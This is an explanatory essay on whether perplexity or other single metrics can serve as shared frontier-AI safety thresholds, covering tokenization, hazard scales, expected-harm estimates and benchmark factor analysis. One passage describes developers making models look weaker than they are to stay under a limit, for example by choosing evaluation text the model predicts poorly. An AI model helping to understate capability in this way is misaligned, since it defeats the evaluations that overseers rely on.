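In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for perplexity as a metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. He thinks the many techniques in a modern AI system mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If so, measuring how well the model predicts text comes close to measuring the source of the system's abilities.

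The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss, the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open problems in mathematics once it reached about 0.76. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 equally likely options for the next fragment of text to about 2.1. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would not cross a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

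Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits, with safeguards required before each step up. Mowshowitz calls perplexity a good candidate for one tracking measure. He also quotes a METR staff member who is unsure that perplexity is the right metric for pacing AI development but thinks it is much better than training compute alone. Much of the recent acceleration comes from more efficient methods, which can lower a model's loss without more compute.

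Developers' losses aren't yet comparable. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, and Anthropic does the same with its code, as Jared Kaplan of Anthropic pointed out in reply. A company with tidy, repetitive code would get a lower loss than one with messy code, even if their models were equally good.

O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, adds that loss depends on how a model divides text into fragments. Suppose developer A's fragments average three characters and its loss is 0.80 per fragment, while developer B's average four characters and its loss is 0.90. B's model predicts the text better despite its higher loss per fragment, because its loss per character is about 0.23, compared with about 0.27 for A.

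Dividing by the number of characters solves that problem, but the developers would still need to use the same text. The text would have to stay secret, or it could end up in the training data and make the models look better than they are. An outside body could keep the text and run the test. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, while Kaplan's reply suggests placing evaluators inside the companies.

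### A common hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, says that AI has "no common measuring stick" and calls for a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the levels with the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would have six months to publish them, and federal examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards.

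This scale is modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and on laboratory biosafety levels. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, which makes laboratories easy to compare, but a biologist who assigns one considers several things, including how easily a microbe spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists. Shared levels can therefore make comparison easy without relying on a single metric. WHO's alert levels for lakes are similar, since an authority can assign the same level based on either biovolume or chlorophyll.

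The proposal names the agencies but not the tests they would use. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, go further into the measurement. They want a common minimum threshold with a shared procedure for measuring it, while any company could set a stricter threshold for itself. For cyberattacks, their common unit is expected harm:

expected harm = attacks attempted per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack

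Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt one kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. Anterola and colleagues then adjust the added harm for how the developer releases the model. Limiting access to trusted customers might halve it, while letting anyone download the model could increase it.

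This puts OpenAI's threshold, which concerns what a model can do, and Google DeepMind's, which concerns added harm, on one scale. But Anterola and colleagues, whose project was designed to make developers comparable, still needed different measures for different dangers. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold. For automated AI research, they used the rate of progress instead of expected harm.

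### The choices inside one number

The expected-harm formula produces a single figure, but people have to choose every number that goes into it, so two analysts could get very different results. Anterola and colleagues anchor their cyber model to an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. Anterola and colleagues describe their values for success rates and the effects of release as illustrations, to be replaced when better evidence is available.

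Weights in an average have a similar effect, and the grading study provides an example. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework in four areas and gave the areas equal weight:

| Developer | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |

Meta is slightly ahead. If the treatment of risks counted double, Google DeepMind would lead 21.8% to 21%. The choice of what to include matters even more. AI Lab Watch, another group that rates developers, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, because it also considered evidence such as safety research. Stelling and colleagues say the two assessments measure different things and can both be useful. But someone who saw only one overall score wouldn't know the order depended on these choices.

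### Training to the target

Once a number has consequences, developers have a reason to change it without changing what it is meant to measure. On an ordinary leaderboard, the incentive is to raise scores, for example by training on questions like those in the test. Under a safety limit, a company might instead prefer its model to look weak, even if the model is no less dangerous. If each company measures its model's loss on its own code, one that wanted to stay under the limit could choose code that its model predicts poorly.

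A company could also obey the limit honestly and improve its models in other ways. The Rupture Brief reports Kaplan's warning that if developers capped only pretraining, they would scale up reinforcement learning instead. "That may be a more dangerous path," he wrote. A limit on loss would have treated two of OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, the same because both have a loss of about 0.904, even though o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's capability index.

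O'Shei objects that perplexity also can't show what an AI agent will do once it has access to other software. He would prefer tests of whether models complete tasks and stay within their permissions. A developer could game those tests too, but would have to game all of them.

### Whether one number carries most of the information

The statistical case for a single metric starts with a table of models and their scores on many tests. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduces the differences between models. If models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, this one sum accounts for most of the variation in scores.

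A single component often explains most of the variation in language models' test scores. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analysed dozens of models and found that the first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation in their scores on standard tests, and the first three together about 97%. The second and third mainly reflected differences in reasoning and programming. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion with newer models in late 2025. In its data, the largest difference after general ability was that some models were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, a pattern typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

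Explaining 80% of the variance in scores is less than it sounds, because variance is measured in squared units. If scores on a typical test have a standard deviation of 20 points, a number that explains 80% of the variance still leaves prediction errors with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Many models would score more than 9 points above or below what their general ability predicted.

The share of variation that general ability explains also depends on which models are in the table. If general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, old and new, and field-specific abilities have a standard deviation of 5, general ability explains 94% of the variation (400 ÷ 425). Among only the most advanced models, general ability might also have a standard deviation of 5, and its share would fall to 50% (25 ÷ 50) even though the field-specific abilities vary as much as before.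 Developers apply their thresholds to the most advanced models, where one number is likely to explain less than it does across all models.

In 1977 the American limnologist Robert Carlson published an index that puts chlorophyll, phosphorus and water clarity on one scale, because the three usually change together. He advised against averaging the scores, since a difference between them can be informative. For example, a lake with 10 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre scores about 53 for chlorophyll. If a white disc lowered into the same lake disappears from sight at only 0.7 metres, the clarity score is about 65. Averaging the two to 59 would hide that the water is murkier than its algae can explain, perhaps because of mud.

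For AI, the leftover variation could include the ability that a threshold is meant to detect. Anthropic's general index, for example, barely reflected Model 2's gains on real research problems. Statistical analysis also cannot find a common factor in abilities that nobody has tested. The standard tests cover language, mathematics and programming far more thoroughly than practical laboratory work, and a model's score on written biology questions has poorly predicted how much it helps a novice in the laboratory.

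A general capability score is more useful for some dangers than for others. Automating AI research takes a wide range of skills, so a model that could do it would probably score high on almost any general measure. Helping someone make a pathogen may take only a narrow set of skills, which a general score might not reflect.
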